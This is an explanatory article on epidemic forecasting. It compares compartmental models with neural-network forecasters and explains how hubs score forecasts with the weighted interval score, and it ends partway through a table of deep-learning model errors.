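# Neural networks and compartmental models in epidemic forecasting, and when policymakers can trust them

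## What does an epidemic forecast predict, and how is it scored?

An epidemic forecast estimates how many people a disease will infect, send to hospital or kill, usually over the next one to four weeks. Health agencies use these estimates to plan beds and staff and to tell the public what to expect. A useful forecast gives a range of outcomes with a probability attached, because a single number doesn't show how uncertain the forecast is.

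The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes such forecasts for influenza. On November 11, 2026, CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026) predicted between 8,300 and 34,400 new admissions in the week ending November 28, a range whose top is about four times its bottom. If 20,000 patients are admitted, the forecast will have been right, but a narrower range that included that number might have been more useful to a hospital manager.

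Forecasters produce such numbers in two main ways. A compartmental model divides a population into disease states and sets the rates at which people move between them. The simplest common version, the SIR model, uses three states, which are susceptible, infectious and recovered. Infections rise while infectious people meet enough susceptible people, and fall when too few remain. To make a forecast, the modeller fits the rates to the counts so far and then runs the model forward. Compartmental models are a type of mechanistic model, which is any model that represents transmission.

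A neural forecaster is a deep neural network, in effect a very large formula with adjustable settings. A training algorithm tunes those settings until the formula turns past weeks of data into good predictions of the weeks that came next. The network contains no description of how disease spreads unless somebody adds one, as some teams do by combining a network with transmission equations in a hybrid model. Other machine-learned models, such as gradient-boosted trees, learn from past data by different algorithms.

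Many working forecasts come from ordinary statistical time-series models rather than neural networks or compartmental models, and the labels for these categories are rough. CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* explains that CDC sorted that season's models by the words in their teams' descriptions. It labeled a model mechanistic if the description included "SEIR" or "renewal", and AI or machine learning if it included "neural", "random forest" or "Bayesian". But Bayesian methods are a way of handling uncertainty that compartmental models can use just as well. A model could also have several labels at once.

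### Counts, delays and revisions

An epidemic forecast predicts a reported number, such as cases, hospital admissions or deaths. Case counts depend on who gets tested. Admissions and deaths depend less on testing but occur later in an illness. FluSight, CDC's influenza forecasting project, originally asked for the share of outpatient visits that involved influenza-like illness. COVID-19 then changed who went to the doctor, and it causes similar symptoms. From the 2021–22 season, the project switched to hospital admissions with laboratory-confirmed influenza. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (Mathis et al., 2024) describes the new target as more directly useful for preparedness, but with very little past data for training models. In England, the health security agency chose its targets with hospital operations managers, according to *Evaluation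 of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England*.

Forecasters receive all of these numbers late. A laboratory or hospital reports to a local health department, which reports to the state, which reports to the national agency, and each step can add a delay, according to *Addressing delayed case reporting in infectious disease forecast modeling*. Agencies therefore publish provisional counts and revise them as the missing reports come in, which is called backfill. Revisions mostly raise case counts, but they can move percentages either way because the numerator and denominator fill in at different speeds.

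Some data sources are revised much more than others. *Real-time forecasting of data revisions in epidemic surveillance streams* (Tang, Rumack and colleagues, 2025) tracked several American COVID-19 series as they were revised. Massachusetts had more than 90% of its confirmed cases for a given day within a week. Insurance claims took far longer to settle, and in most states the figure for August 1, 2021 kept changing for over 180 days. The first published share of claims involving COVID-19 differed from the value 60 days later by roughly 57%, while the typical error in the first release was about 14% for the share of positive antigen tests. Influenza admissions have been steadier still. Mathis and colleagues found that 94% of updates in 2021–22, and 83% in 2022–23, changed a state's weekly count by fewer than ten patients. Admissions may be less steady now, since in November 2026 CDC listed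 30 states, and the country as a whole, where fewer than 80% of hospitals had reported for the latest week.

Bad provisional data do the most harm when an epidemic is changing direction. *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026) reports that live estimates of COVID-19 hospitalisations were mostly higher than the end-of-season estimates. The gaps were widest near the peaks, when activity still appeared to be rising in the live estimates.

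Revisions can also easily make a model look better than it is. A researcher who tests a new method on last year's epidemic will usually download the final, corrected data, which no live forecaster had. *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (2026) examined a set of retrospective forecasts from Google that had scored better than CDC's live ensemble. The gains were concentrated in the places and weeks where the last available data point later changed a great deal, so much of the apparent skill came from knowing the corrections. People who look for early-warning signals make a similar mistake when they ignore reporting delays. *Recommendations for the analysis of leading indicators in epidemic surveillance* notes that a signal that runs two weeks ahead of hospital admissions but takes a week to arrive gives only one week of warning.

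### Forecasts and scenario projections

Many of the epidemic curves that the public saw during COVID-19 were scenario projections rather than forecasts. *Scenario Design for Infectious Disease Projections* (Runge, Shea and colleagues, 2023) defines a forecast as an unconditional prediction of what will happen, and a scenario projection as a conditional prediction of what would happen if certain assumptions held. Forecasters have to allow for everything that might change, including a new variant or a shift in behaviour, while scenario modellers fix some of those things by assumption and usually don't assign the assumptions a probability.

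One example combines three versions of an intervention (nowhere, in one of three places, everywhere) with two values of R0, the average number of people one case infects when everyone is susceptible. A reader compares the six resulting curves, none of which is a prediction of the future, to see whether the best intervention stays the best when R0 is higher.

Fixing the assumptions lets a projection reach much further ahead than a forecast. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub has used horizons of 3 to 24 months, while a typical forecast covers a few weeks. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* attributes the short range of forecasts to behaviour and new variants, which drive the epidemic and become very uncertain at longer range. Projections are harder to score, however. Their assumptions almost never come true exactly, so a large gap between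 the projection and the outcome may reflect a bad model or merely assumptions that didn't hold. A forecast's error can't be explained by unmet scenario assumptions, because a forecast is meant to predict what will actually happen.

### Hubs, baselines and ensembles

A forecast hub collects forecasts from many teams in one format, before the outcome is known, and then scores them. *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* (Kerr, Borchering and colleagues, 2025) traces such hubs to FluSight, which CDC launched in 2013. FluSight shaped the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub of April 2020, and similar hubs now run in Europe and elsewhere. In the 2023–24 FluSight season, teams submitted forecasts every Wednesday for 53 locations (the 50 states, Washington DC, Puerto Rico and the nation). Submission files carry time stamps, so teams can't use information that became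 available later. This is the main reason to trust hub scores over the results a paper reports for its own model on old data.

Each hub compares its models against a baseline, usually a deliberately simple one. CDC's baseline uses last week's count as its median forecast for every coming week and adds a range based on how noisy the counts have been. Even so, in 2023–24 it scored better than nine of the 28 models that CDC evaluated.

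Hubs also combine their entries into an ensemble. CDC takes the median across the models it includes, so one extreme forecast has little effect. The ensemble tends to be steadier than the individual models, though Kerr and colleagues cite research suggesting that an ensemble needs at least four different models to beat a baseline reliably. When models disagree about the timing of a peak, the median forecast tends to be too low during a steep rise and too high during a steep fall.

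### Coverage and calibration

The simplest check on a forecast's ranges is their coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside them. Over many weeks and places, a 50% interval should contain about half of the outcomes and a 95% interval about 95%. A forecaster whose stated probabilities match the observed frequencies is well calibrated.

Forecast intervals can be too wide or too narrow. In Mathis and colleagues' figures for 2021–22, one ensemble's 50% intervals captured 71% of outcomes, so they were wider than necessary, while another entry's 95% intervals captured only 13%. A season's average can also hide poor coverage in the weeks that matter most. The FluSight ensemble's one-week-ahead 95% intervals captured 86% of outcomes over the 2022–23 season, but only 29% in its worst week, as admissions rose sharply that November.

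Coverage alone cannot rank forecasts, because anyone can improve it by widening the range. A forecast of between zero and ten million admissions would cover every outcome but be useless, so a score also has to penalize wide ranges.

### The weighted interval score

The weighted interval score (WIS) evaluates forecasts given as a median and a set of intervals instead of a full probability curve. Bracher, Ray and colleagues set it out in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) for the forecasting hubs, whose teams submit forecasts in this form. FluSight's earlier seasons had used a logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability a forecast gave to the actual outcome. Teams cannot compute that score from intervals alone, and it becomes infinitely bad if the forecast gave the outcome zero probability. *EpiFlow* (2026), a paper on forecasting from wastewater data,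 calls WIS the field's de facto standard.

Each interval first gets a score of its own. Let *l* and *u* be its lower and upper ends, *y* the outcome, and α the probability left outside, so that α is 0.5 for a 50% interval and 0.05 for a 95% one:

$$\mathrm{IS}_{\alpha} = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-y,\,0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y-u,\,0)$$

The first term is the width. The other two are penalties, which apply only if the outcome falls below or above the interval. WIS then combines the scores of all *K* intervals with the error of the median *m*:

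$$\mathrm{WIS} = \frac{1}{K+\frac{1}{2}}\left(\frac{1}{2}\,|y-m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,\mathrm{IS}_{\alpha_k}\right)$$

A lower weighted interval score (WIS) is better, and the score is in the same units as the data, whether patients, cases or deaths. For a single-number forecast, WIS equals the absolute error. The COVID-19 hub used 11 prediction intervals, from 10% to 98%.

With these weights, each patient by which the outcome misses an interval adds one point to the penalty before the final division, whatever the interval's level. Each patient of width adds a quarter of a point for a 50% interval but only a fortieth for a 95% one. The score therefore penalizes width much less in the outer intervals than in the central ones.

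Suppose two forecasts of next week's admissions both have a median of 100 and one 50% interval. The confident forecaster's interval is 80 to 120, and the cautious forecaster's is 50 to 170. With one interval (*K* = 1), the score is the sum of the three parts divided by 1.5.

| 50% interval | Outcome | Median error | Width | Miss | WIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 to 120 | 150 | 25 | 10 | 30 | 43.3 |
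| 50 to 170 | 150 | 25 | 30 | 0 | 36.7 |
| 80 to 120 | 105 | 2.5 | 10 | 0 | 8.3 |
| 50 to 170 | 105 | 2.5 | 30 | 0 | 21.7 |

The wide forecast scores slightly better than the narrow one if 150 patients arrive, but much worse if 105 arrive. The two tie at 60 and at 140, so the narrow forecast scores at least as well even when its range misses the actual number by up to 20 patients.

Suppose a forecaster thinks 105 and 150 are the only possible outcomes. To get the best expected score, she should submit the narrow interval if she gives 105 more than a one-in-three chance, and the wide one if she gives it less. She cannot improve her expected score by overstating or understating her confidence. Statisticians call a score with this property proper.

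WIS builds in a judgement about which errors are worse. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of hospital demand, one centred on 60 beds with a broad spread and one centred on 80 with a tighter spread, when the true figure is 190. The first does better on the logarithmic score because its longer tail gave 190 a slightly higher probability. On WIS, where lower scores are better, the second gets 88.9 and the first 105.3, according to the 2022 *Correction* by Bracher, Ray and colleagues, because more of the second forecast's range lay near 190. A hospital that prepared for the bad case in each forecast would have had 118 beds ready under the first and 128 under the second, so rewarding closeness seems right for planning beds. Bracher and colleagues allow that the harsher logarithmic score may be the better choice where one badly misguided forecast would be ruinous.

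### Relative scores and the log scale

WIS scales with the counts being forecast, so a score of 40 is poor for a small state in summer but excellent for the whole country in January. Hubs therefore report relative WIS, which is a model's score divided by the baseline's. A value below 1 means the model did better than the baseline. If the confident forecaster in the table were the baseline, the cautious one would have a relative WIS of 0.85 in the week of 150 admissions and 2.6 in the week of 105.

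Teams skip some weeks and places, and a team that skipped the hard ones would look more accurate than it is. Many hub evaluations correct for this by comparing models in pairs, using only the weeks and places that both forecast, and then taking the geometric mean of each model's score ratios. Relative scores still depend on the baseline. *EpiFlow* uses ARIMA, a standard time-series method, so its relative scores are not directly comparable with those of a hub whose baseline repeats last week's count.

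Dividing by a baseline does not stop places with the largest counts from dominating a score averaged across places. For 2023–24, CDC took the natural logarithm of both forecasts and outcomes before scoring, which kept states with large counts, such as Texas, from overwhelming those with small counts, such as Wyoming. On that scale, a forecast of 100 against an outcome of 150 has the same error as a forecast of 10,000 against 15,000, whereas in raw counts the second error is a hundred times larger.

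Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, give a further reason, which has to do with how epidemics grow. Infections multiply, so the thing a forecaster really has to get right is the growth rate. Say the outcome is 200. One forecaster said 100 and another said 400; each was out by a factor of two. Raw counts charge the second forecaster twice as much as the first, which favours models that guess low. The log scale charges them the same. (Since zero has no logarithm, scorers commonly add 1 to every count first.)

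When Bosse and colleagues rescored forecasts from the European COVID-19 hub on logs instead of raw counts, missing the start of a wave was penalized more and missing the downturn after a peak was penalized less. Average rankings changed, although the hub's ensemble stayed on top. In the American influenza data for 2022–23, the same five models led on either scale, but one lower-ranked mechanistic model had a relative WIS of 1.88 on raw counts, much worse than repeating last week's number, and 0.82 on logs, clearly better.

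Neither verdict is wrong. Bracher and colleagues had defended scoring raw counts because it draws attention to the places and weeks with the most patients. An official who has to find beds may well agree, but one who wants early notice of a rise will care more about the score on log-transformed counts. Bosse and colleagues recommend reporting both.

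## How does a compartmental model forecast, and why does it miss?

When cases are doubling every few days, forecasting the next week is much easier than forecasting when growth will stop. In a compartmental model, growth stops when too few susceptible people are left. Forecasters can estimate the growth rate from early data long before they can estimate how close the epidemic is to that point, and people often change their behaviour before it gets there. Most large misses come from one of these two problems.

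### The SIR equations

Let *S*, *I* and *R* be the shares of the population that are susceptible, infectious and recovered, so that they add up to 1. The SIR model sets how fast each share changes:

$$\frac{dS}{dt}=-\beta SI,\qquad \frac{dI}{dt}=\beta SI-\gamma I,\qquad \frac{dR}{dt}=\gamma I$$

The transmission rate β is the number of people one infectious person would infect per day if everybody else were susceptible. It depends on how many contacts people have and how easily the disease passes at each contact. The recovery rate γ determines how long people stay infectious, which is 1/γ days on average, or ten days if γ is 0.1.

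One person who infects β people a day for 1/γ days infects β/γ people, so R0 = β/γ. Later in the epidemic, some of the people an infected person meets have already recovered, so the reproduction number at time *t*, Rt, is R0 multiplied by *S*, the share still susceptible. Infections grow while Rt is above 1 and peak when *S* falls to 1/R0. At the start, *S* is close to 1, so the middle equation reduces to exponential growth at a rate of β − γ a day.

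The equations also give the share of people who catch the disease by the end, called the final size. Dividing the equation for *S* by the one for *R* removes time and leaves dS/dR = −R0·S, so *S* shrinks exponentially as *R* grows. When nobody is infectious any more, everyone is either still susceptible or recovered, and the final size *z* satisfies

$$1-z=e^{-R_0 z}$$

With an R0 of 2, infections peak once half the population has caught the disease, but about 80% eventually catch it because the many people infectious at the peak go on to infect others.

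With most diseases, newly infected people cannot infect others straight away. The SEIR model puts them in an exposed state *E*, which they leave at rate α:

$$\frac{dE}{dt}=\beta SI-\alpha E,\qquad \frac{dI}{dt}=\alpha E-\gamma I$$

The exposed period in an SEIR model doesn't change R0 or the final size of the epidemic, but it slows early growth. The same observed growth rate therefore implies a higher R0 in an SEIR model than in an SIR model. If infections grow at 0.2 a day and people are infectious for ten days, the SIR model gives an R0 of 3, while an SEIR model with a two-day exposed period gives 4.2. *Modeling Post-death Transmission of Ebola* describes a similar problem with Ebola, which people can also catch from the dead. In that case, the growth rate doesn't determine R0 even with good outside estimates of the latent and infectious periods.

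A renewal model is a mechanistic model that does without the disease states. It predicts today's cases from those of previous days, weighted by how long one case usually takes to lead to another. Steyn, Parag and colleagues (2025), in *A primer on inference and prediction with epidemic renewal models*, write it as

$$E[C_t]=R_t\sum_{u}C_{t-u}\,\omega_u$$

where *C* is the daily number of cases and ω<sub>u</sub> is the probability that a case follows its source by *u* days. Suppose the gap is one day in 25% of cases, two days in 50% and three days in 25%, and that there were 80 cases yesterday, 60 the day before and 40 the day before that. The weighted sum is 60, so an Rt of 1.5 gives an expected 90 cases today. This basic version contains no stock of susceptible people to use up. Any slowdown has to come from the forecaster's assumptions about future Rt.

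### From case counts to a forecast

Nobody observes *S*, *I* or β directly, so modellers need an assumption about how infections turn into reported cases. *Efficient sequential Bayesian inference for state-space epidemic models using ensemble data assimilation* (Temfack and Wyse, 2026) treats each day's reported count as a random number whose average is a fixed fraction of that day's new cases. Temfack and Wyse set the fraction from expert knowledge, because a fall in reports could otherwise mean less reporting, less transmission or both.

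The modeller then starts many copies of the model with different settings. *Forecasting influenza in Europe using a metapopulation model* used 300 copies, with 40% to 90% of people susceptible and an infectious period of two to seven days. Each copy predicts the next week's cases. When the real count arrives, an algorithm called an ensemble Kalman filter adjusts the copies to bring them closer to it, and the process repeats. Weather forecasters use the same approach, known as data assimilation.

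Suppose the copies predict 100 cases on average, with a variance of 400, and the count turns out to be 130. The modeller allows a variance of 100 for noise in the count. The filter closes 400/(400 + 100), or 80%, of the gap between the average prediction and the count, so the average moves to 124. The filter also corrects quantities that nobody counted, such as β. If copies that predicted ten more cases tended to have a β 0.01 higher, the correction of 24 cases raises the average β by 0.024.

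This arithmetic works best when errors are roughly bell-shaped and relationships roughly linear. A particle filter doesn't need those conditions, but it usually takes much more computing. It weights each copy by how well it predicted the new count, then duplicates the good copies and drops the bad ones. Temfack and Wyse put each kind of filter inside a Bayesian search for the fixed parameters, such as γ, and applied both to the 2022 mpox outbreak in the United States. The estimates were very similar, but the Kalman version took about 16 minutes and the particle version nearly two and a half hours.

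To make the forecast, the modeller stops correcting the copies and lets them run. *Influenza forecast optimization when using different surveillance data types and geographic scale* describes correcting the copies weekly from early October until the forecast date, then running them uncorrected to the end of the season. The spread of the copies gives the forecast its range.

With a constant β and lasting immunity, an SIR model produces a single wave, but COVID-19 came in several. Modellers therefore often let β change over time, commonly as a random walk in which its logarithm moves by a small random amount each day. Some hybrid models use a neural network to set β instead. *Sequential Monte Carlo Squared for online inference in stochastic epidemic models* (2025) tested a random walk on a simulated epidemic with several waves, and the estimated β followed the true value with a small lag. The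 method needed a narrow starting range for γ because changes in γ and β were hard to distinguish from the data.

A random walk is equally likely to go up or down, so once the data stop, the central forecast keeps β near its latest estimate while the range widens. The filter can't predict that people will start to avoid each other next week, because it can only detect such a change a little after it happens.

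### Same growth, different epidemics

Suppose two diseases follow the SIR model exactly. People with the first are infectious for ten days and people with the second for just over three, but those with the second infect others at a faster rate during that time.

| | Long infection | Short infection |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission rate β | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Recovery rate γ | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Early growth per day, β − γ | 0.2 | 0.2 |
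| R0 | 3 | 1.67 |
| Share infectious at the peak | 30% | 9% |
| Share infected in the end | 94% | 68% |

Cases of both infections double every three and a half days, so early counts can't tell them apart. Either set of rates gives nearly the same forecast for the next week or two, but the size of the peak and the effect of control measures differ greatly. If officials halve β, cases of the long infection keep growing at 0.05 a day, while cases of the short one shrink at the same rate.

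Modellers call this an identifiability problem, because several sets of parameter values fit the data equally well. In principle, the two curves separate as fewer people remain susceptible. *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia* confirms that a perfect record of new infections would determine both β and γ. *On Parameter Identifiability in Network-Based Epidemic Models* shows that the growth rate and the final size together would also determine them, but nobody knows the final size until the epidemic is over.

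Real case counts are noisy, and the noise can hide differences in R0 for a surprisingly long time. In *Limits of epidemic prediction using SIR models* (2021), Melikechi, Young and colleagues simulated an epidemic among ten million people with a true R0 of 3, added noise, and fitted an SIR model to the result 1,000 times. Although the data ran until more than half the population had caught the disease, the fitted R0 ranged from 1.88 to 5.01, while β − γ hardly varied.

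They also fitted the model to New York City's COVID-19 cases from February 29 to March 14, 2020. Assuming that the city detected 5% of infections, the best fit had a β of 4.82 and a γ of 4.22, and therefore an R0 of only 1.14. A γ of 4.22 means that people stayed infectious for less than six hours, which is far too short. The growth rate of 0.6 a day is also suspect, because the city was expanding its testing at the time. The best remedy is to estimate γ separately from studies of patients, since it depends mainly on the disease, and then use the growth rate to calculate β.

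In *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time*, Case, Young and Hébert-Dufresne (2023) calculated how quickly a researcher could expect to learn each quantity from daily data on a simulated outbreak. After five days, the researcher would assign the true growth rate over 25 times the probability they gave it at the start. The probability assigned to the true height and timing of the peak rose to over 20 times its initial value by the time the outbreak peaked, which may be too late to prepare for it. R0 and the final size remained poorly known. Mild outbreaks were generally harder to learn about than severe ones, so successful control measures can make their own effects harder to estimate.

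### Unreported infections

Forecasters usually don't know what share of infections gets reported either. In a city of one million people with 10,000 reported cases of the short infection so far, 2% of people have caught the disease if the city detects half of all infections, and 10% have if it detects a tenth. Infections are now growing at 0.19 a day at the higher detection rate and 0.15 at the lower, a gap that noisy counts can easily hide. Yet the epidemic will end with about 340,000 reported cases at the higher rate and about 68,000 at the lower. *A modified Susceptible-Infected-Recovered model for observed under-reported incidence data* explains that early growth is β − γ whatever share gets reported, so modellers can't estimate that share until the growth begins to slow.

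If some people were already immune at the start, waiting for more case data doesn't help. In *Identifiability in Epidemic Models with Prior Immunity and Under-Reporting*, Bergström, Favero and Britton (2026) prove that reported cases alone can never separate the transmission rate β, the share of infections reported and the share of people initially immune, even with flawless counts and a known γ. Two epidemics give the same reported curve if they match on both β divided by the reported share and β multiplied by the share not immune. For example, an epidemic with an R0 of 1.9, 30% of people immune and 40% of infections reported gives the same curve as one with an R0 of 1.33, nobody immune and 28% reported.

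Testing a random sample of people for immunity at the start of an outbreak solves the problem. Bergström and colleagues simulated 100 outbreaks in a town of 10,000 with a true R0 of 1.9, and assumed that researchers had tested 1,000 residents in this way. The estimates of R0 then averaged 1.88, with a standard deviation of 0.09. A survey like this may improve a health agency's long-range forecasts more than a more elaborate model would.

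### Mixing and behaviour

The SIR model also assumes uniform mixing, meaning everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. But a nurse meets far more people than someone who works from home. People with many contacts tend to catch a disease early, and after they recover it spreads more slowly among the rest. A model with uniform mixing therefore tends to overstate the final size of the epidemic.

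Dividing the population into age groups makes a model's mixing more realistic, but it worsens the identifiability problem because three groups need up to nine transmission rates instead of one. *Transmission matrix parameter estimation of COVID-19 evolution with age compartments*, which used data from Argentina, found that cases and deaths by age could not determine all the rates separately. It therefore estimated a simplified set of rates that could still change over time.

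Changes in behaviour can make a forecast wrong much faster. The long infection initially grows at a rate of 0.2 a day, which multiplies infections 16-fold in two weeks. If people cut their contacts by a third on the first day, growth drops to 0.1 a day and infections multiply only fourfold. A forecaster who had estimated every parameter correctly, but assumed that β would stay the same, would predict four times as many infections as occurred.

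In a milder case from Germany, *Regional responsibility and coordination of appropriate inpatient care capacities* reports that a model of hospital demand began to overestimate demand for intensive-care beds around November 12, 2020, nine days after new restrictions began. The restrictions were the most probable cause, since their effect should take about nine days to reach intensive care. The overestimates lasted about a week.

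### Tests on COVID-19 data

*The disutility of compartmental model forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Sudhakar, Bhansali and colleagues, 2024) looks for this kind of bias in a model that had influenced policy in Austin, Texas. The University of Texas team behind the model updated its forecasts on 246 dates between August 2020 and April 2022. Sudhakar and colleagues compared these forecasts with the actual numbers of hospital patients, intensive-care patients and deaths up to 20 days later. They called a period rising if the average daily change over the previous 14 days was positive, which a forecaster would have known at the time.

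The forecasts were too high on average, and more so in surges. Twenty days ahead, they overshot by about 43 hospital patients in falling periods and 169 in rising ones. The overshoot for intensive care was 15 patients in falling periods and 74 in rising ones. The bias for deaths was small.

This would be expected if people become more careful during a surge and the model doesn't anticipate it. But Sudhakar and colleagues did not test that explanation, or their own suggestion that uniform mixing caused the errors. The Austin model did allow for some changes in behaviour by using mobile-phone data to adjust transmission. Its hospital forecasts were also about 20 patients too high in falling periods, even one day ahead. Transmission can hardly explain an error over a single day, so part of the bias probably came from the fitting or the data.

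The difference between rising and falling periods explained only 12% of the variation in the 20-day hospital errors. Forecasts made a few days apart also cover mostly the same days, so the 246 dates provide much less evidence than 246 independent forecasts would. Sudhakar and colleagues nonetheless extend their conclusions to all compartmental models built from differential equations. Results from one model in one metropolitan area can't support such a broad conclusion, especially without a baseline to show whether simpler methods would have done better.

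*Systematic Comparison of Different Compartmental Models for Predicting COVID-19 Progression* (*Epidemiologia*, 2025) examined whether adding compartments improves predictions. It ran four models on US data over five 120-day periods, the first starting in March 2020 and the last in November 2021. The models were SIR, SEIRD (which adds exposed people and deaths), SEAIRD (which also adds people without symptoms) and a simplified version of SIDARTHE, which separates mild from severe illness.

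Simpler models did better in the earliest and latest periods, and SEAIRD and SIDARTHE did better in the three periods between. In spring 2020, SEAIRD far overestimated the peak, at about two million infections, probably because it had many parameters to fit and very little data. The other three models underestimated it. In the Omicron wave of winter 2021–22, SIR came closest to the actual peak among the models that did not update as new data arrived.

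SIR's success with Omicron may well have been luck. The researchers fitted only SEAIRD's parameters to the data and set the other models' parameters in advance to give an R0 between 1.2 and 1.6. SIR had a β of 0.16 and a γ of 0.1 in every period. In a mostly susceptible population, those rates give an epidemic that doubles about every 12 days at first and eventually infects 64% of people. The resulting forecasts happened to suit Omicron but were too high in the three periods before it.

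A version of SEAIRD that refitted its parameters every five days followed the Omicron wave closely. This is good evidence for frequent updating, but it doesn't show that the model could predict the peak well in advance, because each forecast ran only five days before new data corrected it. The models it was compared with had to forecast 120 days from a single starting point.

*Real-time forecasting of COVID-19-related hospital strain in France* is a fairer test, because the team published its forecasts in real time during 2021 and later compared them with standard statistical baselines. When forecasting critical-care occupancy two weeks ahead, its compartmental model clearly beat a naive baseline in only four of 14 areas and clearly lost to a combination of statistical methods in five. At four weeks, the model clearly beat at least one baseline in seven areas, and no baseline clearly beat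 it in any area.

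## How does a neural network forecast case counts, and why does it miss?

A neural network learns to forecast case counts from examples, each of which pairs a stretch of past counts with the counts that came next. Unlike a compartmental model, it doesn't represent susceptible people, so nobody has to estimate how many are left. Its forecasts are most accurate when the coming weeks resemble the examples, and most diseases have only a few seasons of data to learn from.

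### One forecast, step by step

Suppose a region had 80 influenza admissions last week and 100 this week. These two counts are the input window, which usually covers many more weeks. The counts go to a hidden layer, which is a set of units. Each unit multiplies the inputs by weights, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero. One unit subtracts last week's count from this week's, which gives 20. A second unit does the reverse and gets −20, which becomes zero. The output layer starts from the latest count, adds half of the first unit's value and subtracts 0.8 of the second's, for a forecast of 110.

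When admissions fall, the first unit outputs zero and the second is active, so this small network uses different rules for falling and rising admissions. A single weighted sum of the two counts couldn't do that. With more units and layers, the rule can also depend on the time of year or how long a rise has lasted.

The weights start out random, and training adjusts them. If the network forecasts 110 patients and 120 arrive, raising one weight from 0.5 to 0.6 would have brought the forecast to 112. The training algorithm calculates how changing each weight would affect the forecast, moves each one slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and goes on to the next example.

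Teams can add other inputs, called covariates, such as temperature or emergency visits. *Forecasting COVID-19 new cases using NBEATS deep learning and mobility data* describes a network that reads 30 days of data and forecasts the next 14, with people's movements as covariates. The network is built from blocks, each with four hidden layers of 512 units. Even without the covariates, one block has about 800,000 weights, while an SIR model has two rates. A network that large can easily overfit, which means memorizing a few years of daily counts, including the noise. To reduce overfitting, the researchers switched off a random tenth of the units during training. Many teams also stop training when the error on held-back weeks starts to rise.

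A neural network can forecast several weeks ahead in two ways. An iterative network predicts one week, then uses that prediction as input to predict the next. If each step adds a 5% overestimate, the forecast will be about 22% too high after four weeks. A direct network has a separate output for each week and doesn't use its own predictions as input.

### Ranges and the quantile loss

A forecast hub needs ranges, which teams submit as quantiles. The 0.9 quantile is the number that the outcome should fall below 90% of the time. According to *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, the US COVID-19 hub asks for 23 quantiles for each of four weeks, so a direct network needs 92 outputs for every place.

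Modellers train these outputs with the quantile loss, also called the pinball loss. For an outcome *y* and a forecast *q* of the quantile τ, it is

$$L_\tau(y,q)=\begin{cases}\tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y\ge q\\ (1-\tau)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y<q\end{cases}$$

Suppose a network sets its 0.9 quantile at 150 admissions. If 170 patients arrive, the loss is 0.9 × 20, or 18, but if 130 arrive, it is 0.1 × 20, or 2. Raising the forecast by one patient lowers the loss by 0.9 when the outcome is higher and raises it by 0.1 when the outcome is lower. These effects balance when the outcome is higher one time in ten, as it should be for a 0.9 quantile.

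The weighted interval score is twice the average of this loss over all the quantiles, so a team can train a network directly on the score that the hub will use. But the network learns how wide its ranges should be from its errors on past data, so the ranges will be too narrow if the coming season is harder to predict than past ones.

### Recurrence, convolution, graphs and attention

The small network above has a different weight for each week in its window, so it would have to learn to recognize a sudden rise separately at each position. Other designs avoid this.

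A recurrent network processes one week of data at a time and updates a memory at each step, using the same weights every time. The most common kind, long short-term memory (LSTM), also learns how much of its memory to keep and how much to replace.

A temporal convolutional network (TCN) slides one small filter along the whole series. The first of four layers might combine values from neighbouring weeks, and the next three might combine values two, four and eight weeks apart. Each output would then draw on 16 weeks of data.

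Graph networks add geography by treating each place as a point in a network. The model mixes in information from connected places before it forecasts, so a rise in one state can raise the forecast for another. The connections can come from travel data or other links between places. *Integrating Spatiotemporal Features in LSTM for Spatially Informed COVID-19 Hospitalization Forecasting* (2025) used social-media friendships between states, although it fed the result to an LSTM.

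A transformer compares every part of the input with every other part and weights the most relevant parts more heavily, an operation called attention. It can link this week's rise directly to a similar one a year earlier. PatchTST, a transformer for time series, first cuts the series into stretches of several weeks, so it compares the shapes of curves instead of single counts.

Developers often combine these designs. The model behind *Respiratory Illness Forecasts*, a website from the public-health research organization One Health Trust, uses a TCN to compress past data into a numerical summary. A second network, N-BEATS, turns that summary into a forecast. For influenza, the inputs are hospitalizations in 12 hospital systems, local weather, laboratory results and outpatient visits. A second version was also trained on the admissions that states report nationally.

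N-BEATS is a chain of blocks. The first block forecasts whatever pattern it can find and also reconstructs that pattern's share of the input. The network subtracts the reconstruction from the input, passes the remainder to the next block, and adds up all the blocks' forecasts at the end. Documentation from Nixtla, a forecasting-software company, describes a version in which some blocks produce only smooth trends and others only repeating seasonal waves, so a user can look at the two separately. One Health Trust added blocks that produce probabilities.

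One Health Trust reports that its COVID-19 model reduced errors by 34% to 37% compared with existing tools, and that a large academic medical center used it to plan for surges. Those figures come from the developer, but a more independent test now seems to be under way, since CDC (2026) lists OHT_JHU-nbxd, apparently a version of the model, among the flu forecasts for 2025–26.

### Models pretrained on other series

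A pretrained time-series model is trained on other series, such as electricity use or sales, before it is applied to disease data. A team can then use it as it is or fine-tune it by training it further on data for the disease. Chronos, one such model, has a design based on language models. It rounds each value to one of a fixed set of levels and predicts the next level much as a language model predicts the next word.

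In *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting*, Jafari, Fox and colleagues (2026) compared 17 deep-learning models on influenza-like illness in ten US regions. They had about 20 years of weekly data, and trained the models on the earlier years and tested them on the later ones. The table gives the mean squared error for some of the models. Lower is better, and the average covers all four weeks.

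| Model | 1 week ahead | 4 weeks ahead | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of pretrained forecasters | 0.118 | 0.627 | 0.382 |
| PatchTST, pretrained on flu hospitalizations | 0.124 | 0.678 | 0.412 |
| PatchTST, pretrained on road traffic | 0.131 | 0.684 | 0.422 |
| PatchTST, no pretraining | 0.129 | 0.722 | 0.439 |
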